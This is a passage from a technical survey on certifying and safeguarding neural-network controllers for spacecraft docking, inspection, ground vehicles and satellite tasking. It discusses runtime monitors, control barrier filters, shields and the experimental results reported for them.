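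A certificate can also be useful when nobody can verify it in advance. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that a single flight passes through only a tiny part of the state space, so a full proof mostly covers states the craft will never visit. For example, with 100 grid points along each of four dimensions, a full check covers 100 million points, while a check along one path might need only about 100.

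Each time the runtime monitor receives a measurement, it calculates a region containing every state the craft could reach in the next few seconds. A solver then checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region. If they do, the craft is safe for those few seconds. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm and a backup can take over, such as a filter that replaces unsafe thrust commands. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller's internals.

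For the alarm to come early enough, the monitor has to look ahead by the time the backup needs plus two measurement intervals, and finish each check within one interval. At 0.22 m/s, the docking craft needs about 2.6 seconds to stop. With one measurement per second, the monitor would have to look 4.6 seconds ahead and finish each check in under a second. Checks before launch can take hours, but they also have a much larger region to cover.

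Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a satellite rendezvous task and report that it detected faulty certificates with little overhead. The monitor may raise an alarm when the craft is in no danger, because the certificate may fail in a part of the region that the craft would not have entered. The monitor guarantees only safety, so the craft may never dock if alarms keep triggering the backup.

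The predicted region depends on a model of the craft, so a thruster fault could put the craft outside it. Onboard software could also use the docking certificate for a check that needs no prediction, by calculating V after each step and comparing it with the previous value. If V has not fallen, the craft is not behaving as assumed in the proof, because of a weak thruster, a bad sensor or a mistake in the equations. This check comes too late to prevent the first deviation, but it requires only one pass through a small network.

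### Repairing a controller without retraining it

In the docking loop, every counterexample requires retraining both networks, which can change their behaviour in states that had already passed, so Marabou has to check everything again. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a controller that divides the state space into a very large number of cells and issues one command per cell. A repair can then change the command in one cell without changing the others.

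The difficulty is finding the right cell. Once a craft is too close to stop, changing its command to full braking won't help, so the repair has to come at an earlier decision. The method, called ReachECO, finds that decision by working backwards:

1. It follows the set of reachable states forward until some of them could become unsafe, including during the time between decisions.
2. It looks for another command at the last decision that would avoid the violation.
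3. If there is none, it goes back one decision and looks for a command from which the craft can stay safe for one step longer, and so on.
4. It combines all the repairs found so far. If two of them require different commands in the same cell, a solver looks for a consistent choice, and the search goes back further if none exists.
5. It resumes the forward calculation from the first step that the changes affect.

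On a planar docking task, ReachECO repaired three controllers and proved that each is safe until it docks. The one with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. In a car-following task, repairs changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, while retraining the same type of controller on the failures changed about 97%. In that comparison, both methods had a formula for the states from which a crash is unavoidable. Without any such information, ReachECO had to search much further back, which increased the average time on a smaller version of the task from 3 seconds to 163.

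In a third task, a controller for a simulated car made no mistakes in 1,000 runs, so testing alone would not have led to a repair. The analysis found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO fixed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether the violation was real or came from approximations in the analysis, but this doesn't matter for certification because the repaired controller passes either way.

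The method depends on the cells, so it can't patch a ReLU network like the one in the docking proof. It also proves less about docking, because a controller that never reaches an unsafe state counts as certified even if the craft hovers at a safe distance forever and never docks.

### Larger networks and continuous time

Mandal and colleagues chose the smallest networks for which their loop would finish in a reasonable time. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) addresses much larger ones. Its certificates come from an optimisation over matrices, which in earlier versions of this approach grow with the total number of units in the network. The simplest way to avoid this growth is to summarise the network by a single number, the most that its output can change for a given change in input, but this discards so much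 information that many stable systems fail the test. Wang and colleagues keep more of the interaction between network and vehicle, and the size of their final conditions depends only on the last two layers, however many layers the network has.

Wang and colleagues' method can also account for delays, thruster limits, and unmodeled dynamics, provided these effects can be bounded. The docking proof includes none of them. But Wang and colleagues prove different properties. They show that flights from different starting states converge and that the effect of a disturbance on the flight is limited. A craft with both properties could still exceed the speed limit as it approaches the dock.

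Yarbrough and colleagues remove the gaps between decisions by working with the exact equations in continuous time. Their tool, Hyperlyve, trains a Lyapunov function in a counterexample-guided loop much like the one for docking. It first divides the state space into pieces in which each ReLU of the certificate is either always on or always off, so the certificate is linear within each piece. If the certificate is positive at every corner of a piece, it is positive throughout the piece. Its slope there is also constant, which makes it much easier to check that the certificate falls along every path. Hyperlyve can check the pieces in parallel, and it finds them more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

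Hyperlyve proves that a system settles at a chosen point, but it doesn't handle unsafe states that the system must avoid on the way. It also assumes that the closed-loop equations are smooth. The docking craft's equations aren't smooth, because its controller uses ReLUs and its thrust stops increasing abruptly once it reaches 1 newton.

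## Docking and inspection with run time assurance

The docking proof covers only small networks that Mandal and colleagues retrained until they passed verification. Run time assurance requires a proof only for a separate component that can overrule the network, so the network can be any size and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

Fighter aircraft already fly with such a component. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same idea works whatever the main controller is.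 The main controller in the F-16 was a person, but it could also be a neural network.

### From Simplex to filters

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described an older form of the idea, the Simplex architecture, in a 1996 report. Simplex has an unverified primary controller that performs well, a verified backup that may perform worse, and a monitor that switches between them.

For the docking craft, the backup is braking at full thrust. Each second, the monitor calculates where the network's command would take the craft. If the craft would stay clear of the dock and still have at least 6v² metres left at the end of the second, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the craft brakes. The craft always has room to stop, for the same reason as under the hand-written braking rule.

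Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, distinguish two ways to decide whether a command is safe. Explicit monitoring tests a formula, such as d ≥ 6v². Implicit monitoring simulates the backup controller from the state the command would lead to, and accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no rule. Implicit monitoring suits vehicles for which nobody can write such a formula, but it needs more computing time.

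Filters also differ in how they intervene. A switching filter, as in Simplex, replaces the network's whole command with the backup controller's. An optimisation filter changes the network's command by the smallest amount that keeps the craft safe.

### The least sufficient braking

Suppose the craft is 6.5 metres from the dock, closing at 1 m/s, and the network commands it to coast. One second later it would be 5.5 metres away but would need 6 metres to stop, so the filter must override the command. A switching filter applies the full 1 newton of braking, while an optimisation filter searches for the weakest braking that still lets the craft stop in time.

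Braking at a m/s² for one second cuts the speed to 1 − a and leaves 5.5 + a/2 metres. The craft can still stop if

5.5 + a/2 ≥ 6(1 − a)²

which rearranges to 6a² − 12.5a + 0.5 ≤ 0. The smallest a that satisfies this is about 0.041 m/s², and a 12 kg craft needs 0.49 newtons to achieve it.

After the gentle first second, the craft is 5.52 metres away at 0.96 m/s. This is exactly its stopping distance, so the filter has to brake at full thrust from then on. If the network keeps coasting, the switching filter instead brakes fully for six seconds, lets the network coast for one, then brakes fully for six more.

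Engineers can make an optimisation filter act earlier by limiting how fast the spare room may shrink. Let h = d − 6v² be the spare room and F the braking force in newtons. In continuous time, h changes at a rate of −v(1 − F), so it holds steady under full braking and shrinks at v metres per second while the craft coasts. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than kh, where k is a constant the designer chooses:

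−v(1 − F) ≥ −kh, or F ≥ 1 − kh/v

With k = 1 per second, the craft at 6.5 metres has h = 0.5 and needs at least 0.5 newtons of braking force, close to the answer for one-second steps. With k = 0.1, the filter would have started to brake at 16 metres. In both cases, the required force approaches 1 newton as h approaches zero, which is the most the thruster can supply.

This is a control barrier condition, and h is a control barrier function. For a vehicle with state x whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves this problem at every step:

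minimise ‖u − u_des‖²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the network's command, u is the command that goes to the thrusters, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero, such as α(h) = kh. The first term of the condition is the rate at which h changes. Each additional rule adds its own h and condition. The conditions are linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which small computers can solve quickly. But the condition is for continuous time, while a flight computer holds each command for a whole time step, so a careful design needs either some margin or a discrete-time version of the condition.

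Finding h is the hard part. School algebra is enough to find it for a craft moving in a straight line, but a satellite that moves and turns in three dimensions has many more variables. Garcia Burgos (2023), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints and Safety Certificates for Uncertainty Characterization*, trained neural networks to serve as barrier functions for satellites working near each other. A learned h must be verified before a filter that uses it can guarantee anything, which is the same problem described in the previous section.

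### Four filters on the same approach

Dunlap and colleagues work with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which has done much of the research on such filters for spacecraft. They compared all four combinations on a simulated craft, again with a mass of 12 kg and a thrust of 1 newton, but now with thrust along each of three axes. An aggressive classical controller, which did not account for the safety limits, flew the craft towards the target from 9.85 km away. The filters had to enforce a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, down to 0.2 m/s at the target, and a cap of 10 m/s along each axis.

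| Filter | Computing time (explicit switching = 1) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1 | Held the craft at the limit |
| Explicit optimisation | 3.25 | Slowed the craft before it reached the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.3 | Switched rapidly back and forth between the controllers |
| Implicit optimisation | 13.3 | Looked the same as explicit optimisation |

All four filters kept the spacecraft within its constraints. The demonstration used a single starting point, so it illustrates how the filters behave but is weak evidence about their reliability. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever designers can define the safe set. For operational use, they recommend optimisation-based filters, which interfere least with the primary controller.

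The backup controller for the implicit filters steers the craft into a parking orbit, an ellipse around the target that the craft can follow without using fuel. The backup also provides a second layer of protection if the filter fails or an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour. The craft can switch to it and keep using it until some condition is met, which prevents rapid switching. The last layer is the safe mode that spacecraft already have, in which the craft points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions.

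### Inspection and fuel

AFRL later moved from docking to inspection, in which one or more craft fly around a target and look at every sunlit part of it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips et al., 2025) describes a filter that enforces 14 constraints at once. These include limits on speed and distance, and the craft must not overheat, let its battery run down, or point sensitive instruments at the Sun. It must also be passively safe, which means that if its thrusters fail, it must stay clear of the target for an extended period while drifting.

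Most of these constraints take the form of barrier functions. The fuel limit does not, so the team handled it by switching, an approach that *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) also simulates. Unlike speed, fuel cannot be regained, and a filter that only blocked thrust at the limit could leave the craft drifting towards the target with no permitted way to avoid it. The craft must therefore switch while it still has enough fuel to reach somewhere safe, and a parking orbit is an obvious choice.

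### Does a network learn to lean on the filter?

Designers can also run the filter during training so that the network never experiences a violation, but the network may then never learn to avoid one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 networks on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking in a plane, and docking in three dimensions. They used two learning algorithms and trained ten networks from different random seeds in each of 88 set-ups. They then ran each finished network 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

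The docking craft started at rest 100 to 150 metres away. It docked if it came within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s, and had to obey a speed limit on the way. These are the results for planar docking with an explicit switching filter and PPO, a common learning algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy:

| Training | Docked, filter on (%) | Docked, filter off (%) | Interventions per flight, filter on | Violations per flight, filter off |
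|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60 | 47 | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67 | 68 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85 | 83 | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88 | 89 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Filter, network learns from the corrected command | 0 | 0 | 371 | 18 |

Docking rates alone are not enough to judge the networks in the third row. These networks docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it they broke the rules in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average flight. When the filter was on, it overrode them in about 69% of steps. A small penalty for each intervention cut the number of interventions from 242 per flight to about one.

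For networks trained with an implicit switching filter, dependence on the filter also showed in the docking rate. Networks trained without a penalty docked in 92% of planar runs with the filter on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, networks trained with a penalty docked about equally often with the filter on (89%) and off (92%). On the pendulum task, networks trained with the same filter balanced perfectly with or without it, whether or not training included a penalty.

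Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks sometimes come to depend on the filter, and that this is partly due to chance, because networks trained with different random seeds behaved differently. In the AFRL programme overview, Hobbs and colleagues go further, saying that networks will become dependent unless the reward discourages it. The pendulum results don't support so general a claim.

None of the networks docked in the set-up shown in the last row of the table, where the training data recorded the filter's command as if the network had chosen it. This is surprising because it seems a sensible way to teach by example. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the constant corrections near the limits kept the networks from exploring alternatives.

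Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a filter but with a penalty for violations was the most consistently effective, although training with both did better in the table above. The other algorithm, SAC, hardly ever docked in planar runs with the explicit switching filter, whatever the set-up. They attribute this partly to a reward designed with PPO in mind, so their finding that PPO benefits more from a filter may not hold for other rewards. They left the size of the penalty and the effect of sensor noise to later work.

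*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a clearer benefit on three other simulated tasks, where the network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the network trained without the filter, the average wait fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds for a quadrotor. Both systems also strayed much further from their targets. But the experiment also removed the penalty for triggering the filter, so it's unclear which of the two helped. Hamilton's results suggest that the penalty matters a lot.

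A learned controller can also activate the filter less often than a hand-written one. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) cites a simulation of satellite imaging in which a rule-based policy activated the safety system 6.85% of the time and a learned policy never did.

### Constraints in training only

By contrast, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) left out the filter in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, a European Space Agency conference paper on a small refuelling craft. The craft has 17 operational limits, including an approach corridor and a limit on closing speed that depends on range. During training, larger violations were more likely to end the run. The finished network has 75,273 parameters and runs with no monitor.

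The network trained with constraints captured the target in 78.7% of simulated runs, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points. A classical controller captured it every time but breached at least one limit in 33.1% of steps. The network's overall violation rate was about a third of the classical controller's. Training with constraints therefore made violations rarer, but the network missed roughly one capture in five, and the training guaranteed neither safety nor capture.

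The comparison does not include either controller with a filter behind it, as this section suggests. The classical controller would be the more interesting one to test, since it already captures every time and a filter can correct its kind of weakness. It might no longer capture every time with a filter holding it inside all 17 limits, because a craft that has to slow down or leave its path may run out of time or fuel.

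### A monitor derived from a proof

Dunlap and colleagues wrote their filters by hand from a mathematical argument, so a mistake in turning the argument into code would undermine the guarantee. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues avoid this step by using a tool that generates the monitor from the proof.

Their network drives an autonomous US Army ground vehicle towards a waypoint, which specifies a position, a heading and a speed limit. The vehicle has a minimum turning radius, so from some positions it can no longer reach the waypoint with the right heading. The proof treats those positions as unsafe.

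With ordinary coordinates for position and velocity, attempts to simplify the resulting formulas in a computer algebra program took hours. The team instead described the vehicle by two points, the centres of its tightest left and right turns. Each centre has its own forbidden zone, bounded by straight lines and part of a circle, and the team could analyse the two zones separately.

They proved two theorems in KeYmaera X, the program that also checked the control envelopes for aircraft:

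1. If the vehicle is in a safe state and takes a safe action, it stays in a safe state.
2. In every safe state, either the vehicle has reached the waypoint or there is a safe steering command that its steering limits allow.

Without the second theorem, the monitor could reject the network's command and have nothing to replace it with. The two theorems still don't prove that the vehicle arrives, because a vehicle that stops in a safe state satisfies both of them forever.

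A tool called ModelPlex then turned the proof into inequalities that the vehicle's computer can evaluate almost instantly. Teuber and colleagues used a similar method for aircraft, but they checked the whole network against the envelope in advance, while this monitor checks each command during the drive. The proof took several months and was at least four times as large as the team's earlier proof about waypoints.

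In a simple simulation, an early network reached more than 99% of the feasible waypoints, and the safety system also worked. These results did not carry over to the real vehicle, which responded to commands more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. The team retrained the network in a much more realistic simulation, after which it drove well. Army testers reported that it kept closer to the planned path than the existing controller but sometimes accelerated too aggressively.

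Retraining fixed the network, but the proof still assumes that the steering responds instantly, the computer can react at any moment, and the ground is flat. Kopylov and colleagues therefore say that the safety net does not yet apply to the real vehicle. The network worked on the vehicle, but without the safety net, even though the approach is meant to let the network change while the proof stays the same. A more realistic proof looks out of reach with their current method, and they hope to use machine learning to find parts of it.

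### What the guarantee depends on

The waypoint case shows how much run time assurance depends on the model, as Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge in their tutorial. One remedy is to design for the worst case, for example by requiring a stopping distance of 6.7v² metres in case the docking craft's thruster delivers only 0.9 newtons. AFRL researchers have also developed a more general filter that allows for any disturbance up to a known bound, though someone still has to establish that bound.

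The filter also depends on accurate measurements of the craft's position and speed. If the speed sensor reads 5% low, a craft moving at 1 m/s appears to need 5.4 metres to stop when it needs 6. An optimisation filter that intervenes only at the last moment will then brake about 0.6 metres too late, and the craft will hit the dock at about 0.3 m/s. The network usually relies on the same sensors, so one fault can cause errors in both the controller and the filter meant to correct it.

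A backup controller has to work from every state in which the filter might switch to it. An implicit monitor tests this by simulation, but only for a limited time. Dunlap and colleagues simulated five seconds ahead, but a 12 kg craft moving at 10 m/s needs two minutes to stop with 1 newton of thrust. A five-second simulation can't show that the remaining 115 seconds are safe unless it ends in a state that engineers have already proved safe, such as a parking orbit.

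Dunlap and colleagues also try to prove that the thrusters are strong enough to keep the craft within the speed limit, which falls as the craft gets closer. By their formula, this takes a deceleration of about 0.29 m/s² at a distance of 10 km. They mistakenly compare that figure directly with the thruster's force of 1 newton, which slows a 12 kg craft by only 0.083 m/s². With the mass included, the condition holds only out to about 2.9 km. The conclusion may well survive, because beyond about 2.4 km the separate cap of 10 m/s per axis keeps a craft approaching along one axis below the distance-based limit, but the paper doesn't make this argument. A proof about a filter still needs checking, but it is far shorter than a proof about a network, and a reader can find a mistake like this one with a calculator.

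Constraints can also conflict, even if the craft could satisfy each one alone. Suppose an operator adds a rule that the docking craft must keep moving at 0.05 m/s or more. At 1.5 centimetres from the dock, the craft must brake fully to satisfy the stopping rule but cannot do so without breaking the new one, so the quadratic program has no solution. Dunlap and colleagues dealt with conflicts in their explicit switching filter by giving one speed limit priority over the others. AFRL's prototype interface lets operators rank the constraints, change their values, or switch them off. This is useful in an emergency, but a proof for one group of settings may not hold for another, so the analysis has to include every combination an operator can select.

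Run time assurance does not ensure that the craft docks. In the experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, even the best group in the table failed to dock in 12% of runs with the filter on. According to the tutorial, run time assurance should add to confidence in a primary controller and can't replace it.

### What aviation standards ask for

Commercial aviation allows a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", which means less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb from the docking tests, demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure. The tutorial presents run time assurance as a near-term route to certification, because the network itself no longer has to meet standards written for conventional software.

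ASTM International's standard practice F3269, published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and broadened in 2021, takes that approach. It describes how to surround a complex function with a monitor and recovery functions that keep the aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds, so that most of the assurance work goes into those simpler parts.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more evidence about the learned function itself. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers the function's operating conditions, the data, the training process, and how well people can understand the results. The guidance deals with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint draft by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, also sets out a development process for learned components. Its planned first edition concentrates on supervised models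 that stop learning before they enter service.

The ACAS Xu networks fit that description because they learned to imitate a table and did not change afterward, but a docking network trained by trial and error does not fit it. These documents apply only to aircraft. If a similar controller were to fly on an aircraft, F3269 would be the easiest of the three for its developers to apply. They would still have to show that the monitor's model matches the aircraft, which is where the waypoint project got stuck.

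## Satellite tasking with shields

An Earth-observing satellite must repeatedly choose whether to photograph a target, turn its solar panels to the Sun, send stored pictures to a ground station, or unload its reaction wheels. Reaction wheels turn the satellite by changing how fast they spin. Small outside torques make them build up speed over time, so the satellite sometimes has to unload them by firing its thrusters to slow them down. If the satellite takes too many pictures, then hours later it may run out of power, or its wheels may be too close to their maximum speed to turn it as needed.

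The filters for docking and inspection corrected a continuous thrust command. A tasking controller instead picks from a short list of choices every few minutes, so engineers can model its problem with a finite set of states and compute in advance which choices are safe in each one. A component called a shield enforces those limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to compute a shield for a learned controller.

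### From a rule to an automaton

The rule must be in a form a program can process. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not", including G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). "The battery is never empty" becomes G(¬empty). If the camera must stay off for one step after each picture, the rule is G(image → X ¬image).

A program then translates the formula into an automaton, which reads the satellite's history one step at a time and stores only the information needed to check the rule. The automaton for the camera rule has three states: "ready", "resting" and "broken". Taking a picture moves it from "ready" to "resting", and any other activity moves it back. Taking a picture in the "resting" state moves it to "broken", where it stays. The satellite obeys the rule as long as the automaton never reaches "broken".

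Manganaris and colleagues note that every formula in this logic has an equivalent automaton. Shields of this type enforce only safety properties, because no single choice can violate a liveness property such as "the satellite eventually sends its data".

### Keeping a way out

The shield also needs a finite model of what each activity might do. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, but it must include every relevant behaviour of the real satellite. The program pairs the model's states with the automaton's into combinations such as "three units of charge, camera resting", and treats the result as a game in which the satellite chooses an activity and an opponent chooses the worst outcome the model allows.

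To solve the game, the program marks every state in which the rule is broken. It then marks every state in which every activity might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning region, from which the satellite can always uphold the rule. The shield permits an activity only if every possible outcome stays inside this region.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres and the model counts anything above 99 as too full. Solving the game produces the 93-litre limit automatically,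 whereas someone had to work out 6v² for the docking craft by hand.

A satellite's battery works in a similar way. Suppose that taking a picture uses one unit of charge with probability 0.9 and two units with probability 0.1, that charging adds one unit, and that an empty battery is unsafe. Charging is always possible, so every level from one unit upwards is in the winning region. The shield then depends on where a picture could lead:

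| Charge before the picture | Charge after the picture | Strict shield | Shield that tolerates a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Empty | Charge only | Charge only |
| 2 units | 1 unit (90%) or empty (10%) | Charge only | Picture or charge |
| 3 units | 2 units (90%) or 1 unit (10%) | Picture or charge | Picture or charge |

As with the docking filters, the network can be any size. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for a water tank, a simulated car, a robot on a grid and a Pac-Man-like game in under seven seconds each.

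The shield provably never permits a violation as long as the real system behaves as the model allows. If a picture used three units of charge, which the model does not allow, the guarantee would no longer apply. The program counts such an event as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.

### Tolerating some risk

A strict shield treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as one that happens half the time. In a detailed model, almost every activity has some small chance of ending badly, so the shield may permit nothing. A probabilistic shield instead permits an activity if its risk is below a threshold.

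The threshold usually limits the risk of a single decision, but the risk accumulates over many decisions. In the battery example, a satellite that takes a picture at two units survives with probability 0.9. If it takes twenty pictures, recharging to two units before each one, it survives them all with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. It has about an 88% chance of running out of power, even though each decision met the 10% limit.

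The satellite also gains very little from this risk. Taking a picture uses 1.1 units on average and charging adds one, so the satellite has to spend about half its time charging under either shield. The more tolerant shield only lets it work with one unit less in reserve.

### Five pictures in alternating modes

*Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) applied probabilistic shields to a simulated satellite with four modes: charging, unloading the wheels, and two kinds of imaging. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 10 units chose a mode every three minutes. In the main experiment, the satellite had three orbits (90 decisions) to take at least five pictures, alternating between the two imaging modes. A picture counted only if the satellite was pointing accurately and turning slowly enough.

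They wrote the task in temporal logic as a nested formula, in which a and b stand for acceptable pictures in the two modes:

F(a ∧ XF(b ∧ XF(a ∧ XF(b ∧ XF a))))

The safety rule, G(¬(low power ∨ fast wheels)), required that the satellite's charge never fall below 20% and its wheel speed never exceed 80% of the maximum.

Reed and colleagues derived the reward from the seven-state automaton for the combined task and safety rule, rather than writing it by hand. The network receives a reward whenever the automaton advances or the task is complete. If the network breaks the safety rule, it loses one point and the run ends. It can start the task again after completing it, so finishing quickly and often earns more reward.

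An existing method rewarded only completion of the task, which gave an exact relation between the reward and the probability of success. This made training difficult because the satellite had to take five pictures before receiving any reward, and it failed in 38.9% of runs after training. Reed and colleagues gave up the exact relation by adding rewards for intermediate steps, and the failure rate fell to 1.4%.

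### Three shields

Reed and colleagues first considered the strict approach, which never permitted any action in their model. They then designed three probabilistic shields, each with a threshold of 5%:

- The one-step shield permits a mode if the probability of breaking the rule at the next step is below the threshold. It guarantees nothing after that, so it may let the satellite enter a state with no safe way out.
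- The two-step shield also treats a state as unsafe if no permitted mode exists there. It works backwards from such states until it finds no more. At each step, the satellite then has at least a 95% chance of reaching a state from which it can make another permitted choice.
- The Q-optimal shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule over a longer period, which can be unlimited. It permits a mode if the risk is below the threshold, assuming that the satellite makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

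The one-step and two-step shields can differ when the satellite in the battery example is about to enter the Earth's shadow. Suppose it can't charge there and uses at least one unit per step. If it takes a picture with two units left, it will probably be in the shadow with one unit left and run out a step later. A one-step shield with a 10% tolerance allows the picture, while a two-step shield forbids it.

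The Q-optimal guarantee, which Reed and colleagues describe as the strongest, still doesn't limit the total risk of a flight, because the satellite goes back to following the network after each action instead of making the safest choices. In the battery example, taking a picture at two units has a 10% risk if the satellite only charges from then on. A Q-optimal shield with a 10% tolerance would therefore permit the picture, and permit another after the next charge, so twenty pictures would still carry an 88% risk.

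The table shows how the satellite did in 1,000 simulated runs per row, with and without the Q-optimal shield:

| Training | Shield in operation | Completed the task (%) | Broke the safety rule (%) | Satellite failed (%) | Overrides per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, no shield | No | 92.7 | 55.3 | 10.9 | |
| Task and safety rule, no shield | No | 90.9 | 11.7 | 1.4 | |
| Task only, no shield | Yes | 79.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 14.2 |
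| Task and safety rule, no shield | Yes | 85.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Task only, with shield | Yes | 63.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 44.2 |
| Task and safety rule, with shield | Yes | 73.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 49.1 |

Adding the shield to the network that had learned the safety rule cut violations from 11.7% to 0.4% of runs, but lowered task completion by about six percentage points. The one-step and two-step shields did about as well, with violations in 0.4% to 1.2% of runs. No shielded satellite failed. By the rule of thumb from the docking tests, 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%.

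Reed and colleagues note that the violation rate stayed below their 5% threshold, but the threshold applies to a single decision, while the rate is measured over runs of 90 decisions. If each decision carried a 5% risk, about 99% of runs would include a violation. The low rates are good test results, but the guarantee doesn't explain them. Reed and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates the risks, which would also explain why three shields with such different guarantees behaved almost identically.

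### Training with the shield on

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields to work both during and after training. A shield in front of the network gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a shield behind the network replaces any unsafe choice. The second arrangement also works with a network already trained without a shield. In their experiments, a simulated car with a shield never crashed while learning to drive around a block, and it learned faster than a car without one.

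Avoiding crashes during training matters for a real robot, but a satellite's network learns in simulation, where a dead battery does no harm. Shielding during training is therefore worthwhile only if it produces a better network. Reed and colleagues found that it produced a worse one in their experiments. The shield overrode more than half of the network's choices, and the satellite completed its task less often than when the network had trained without a shield. They recommend training without a shield but with the safety rule in the reward, then adding the shield for operation.

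However, they did not penalize their networks when the shield overrode them, although such a penalty had greatly reduced interventions in the docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues. In *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2026) studied this kind of penalty for satellites. Training with both a shield that replaced unsafe actions and a penalty for each intervention led to a higher total reward and fewer interventions in testing. They also found that shielded satellites performed about as well as the best unshielded ones, with fewer safety violations.

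The missing penalty is therefore a likely reason for the poor results of shielded training in 2024. But penalties don't always help. When Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to avoid a moving obstacle on a grid, it found the best route only when it received no penalty and gave the shield three ranked actions. With a penalty, it learned a worse route. A penalty may train a network to stay away from the limits even when the best solution is near them.

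### Ninety orbits

A satellite can survive three orbits while its battery slowly runs down, so passing a three-orbit test is weak evidence that it will survive a long mission. In the earlier *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained networks on three orbits and tested them on 90 orbits, or almost six days at an altitude of 500 km. The satellite could charge, send data, unload its wheels or photograph any of the next 32 targets, out of 1,000 to 10,000 requests in total. A run ended early if the battery was empty or the wheels exceeded their maximum speed.

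Three networks were trained without a shield. The first trained under normal conditions, and the second trained with stronger external torques to make it more cautious. The third, greedy network had such a large battery and such a high wheel-speed limit during training that it only had to learn to take pictures and send data, not to stay safe. In operation, shielded satellites collected less reward per orbit but more in total, because they survived longer. The networks that had learned about safety could also outperform the greedy one behind the same kind of shield, especially when there were many targets. A shield can keep a greedy satellite alive, but it doesn't schedule charging to minimize missed pictures.

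These long runs are tests, and a probabilistic guarantee for a mission this long would be much harder to obtain. No activity in the simulation lasts more than five minutes, so 90 orbits include at least 1,700 decisions. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per decision would have to be below about one in 170,000. Reed and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each state and mode in their model. Even if none had ended in a violation, that result would show only that the risk is below about one in 3,300.

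Operators of real satellites have used methods other than shields. Whitney and Melville trained a network to choose between drifting, charging and unloading the wheels of a shoebox-sized satellite. They plotted the network's choices across sampled combinations of battery charge and wheel speed so that operators could see whether the choices made sense. They then arranged for the network to receive telemetry on the satellite without authority to issue commands. In a later phase, it would recommend actions for people to approve.

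NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory has used a learned scheduler by default since its mission began. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) reports that the learned schedules meet the mission's constraints "with overwhelming probability". The team can retrain the network in under six hours when the constraints change, so it doesn't need one network that copes with every situation. A schedule is also easier to check than a network that reacts on board, because it is a finite list that a conventional program can compare with every constraint before the spacecraft carries it out.

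### A satellite in a hundred cells

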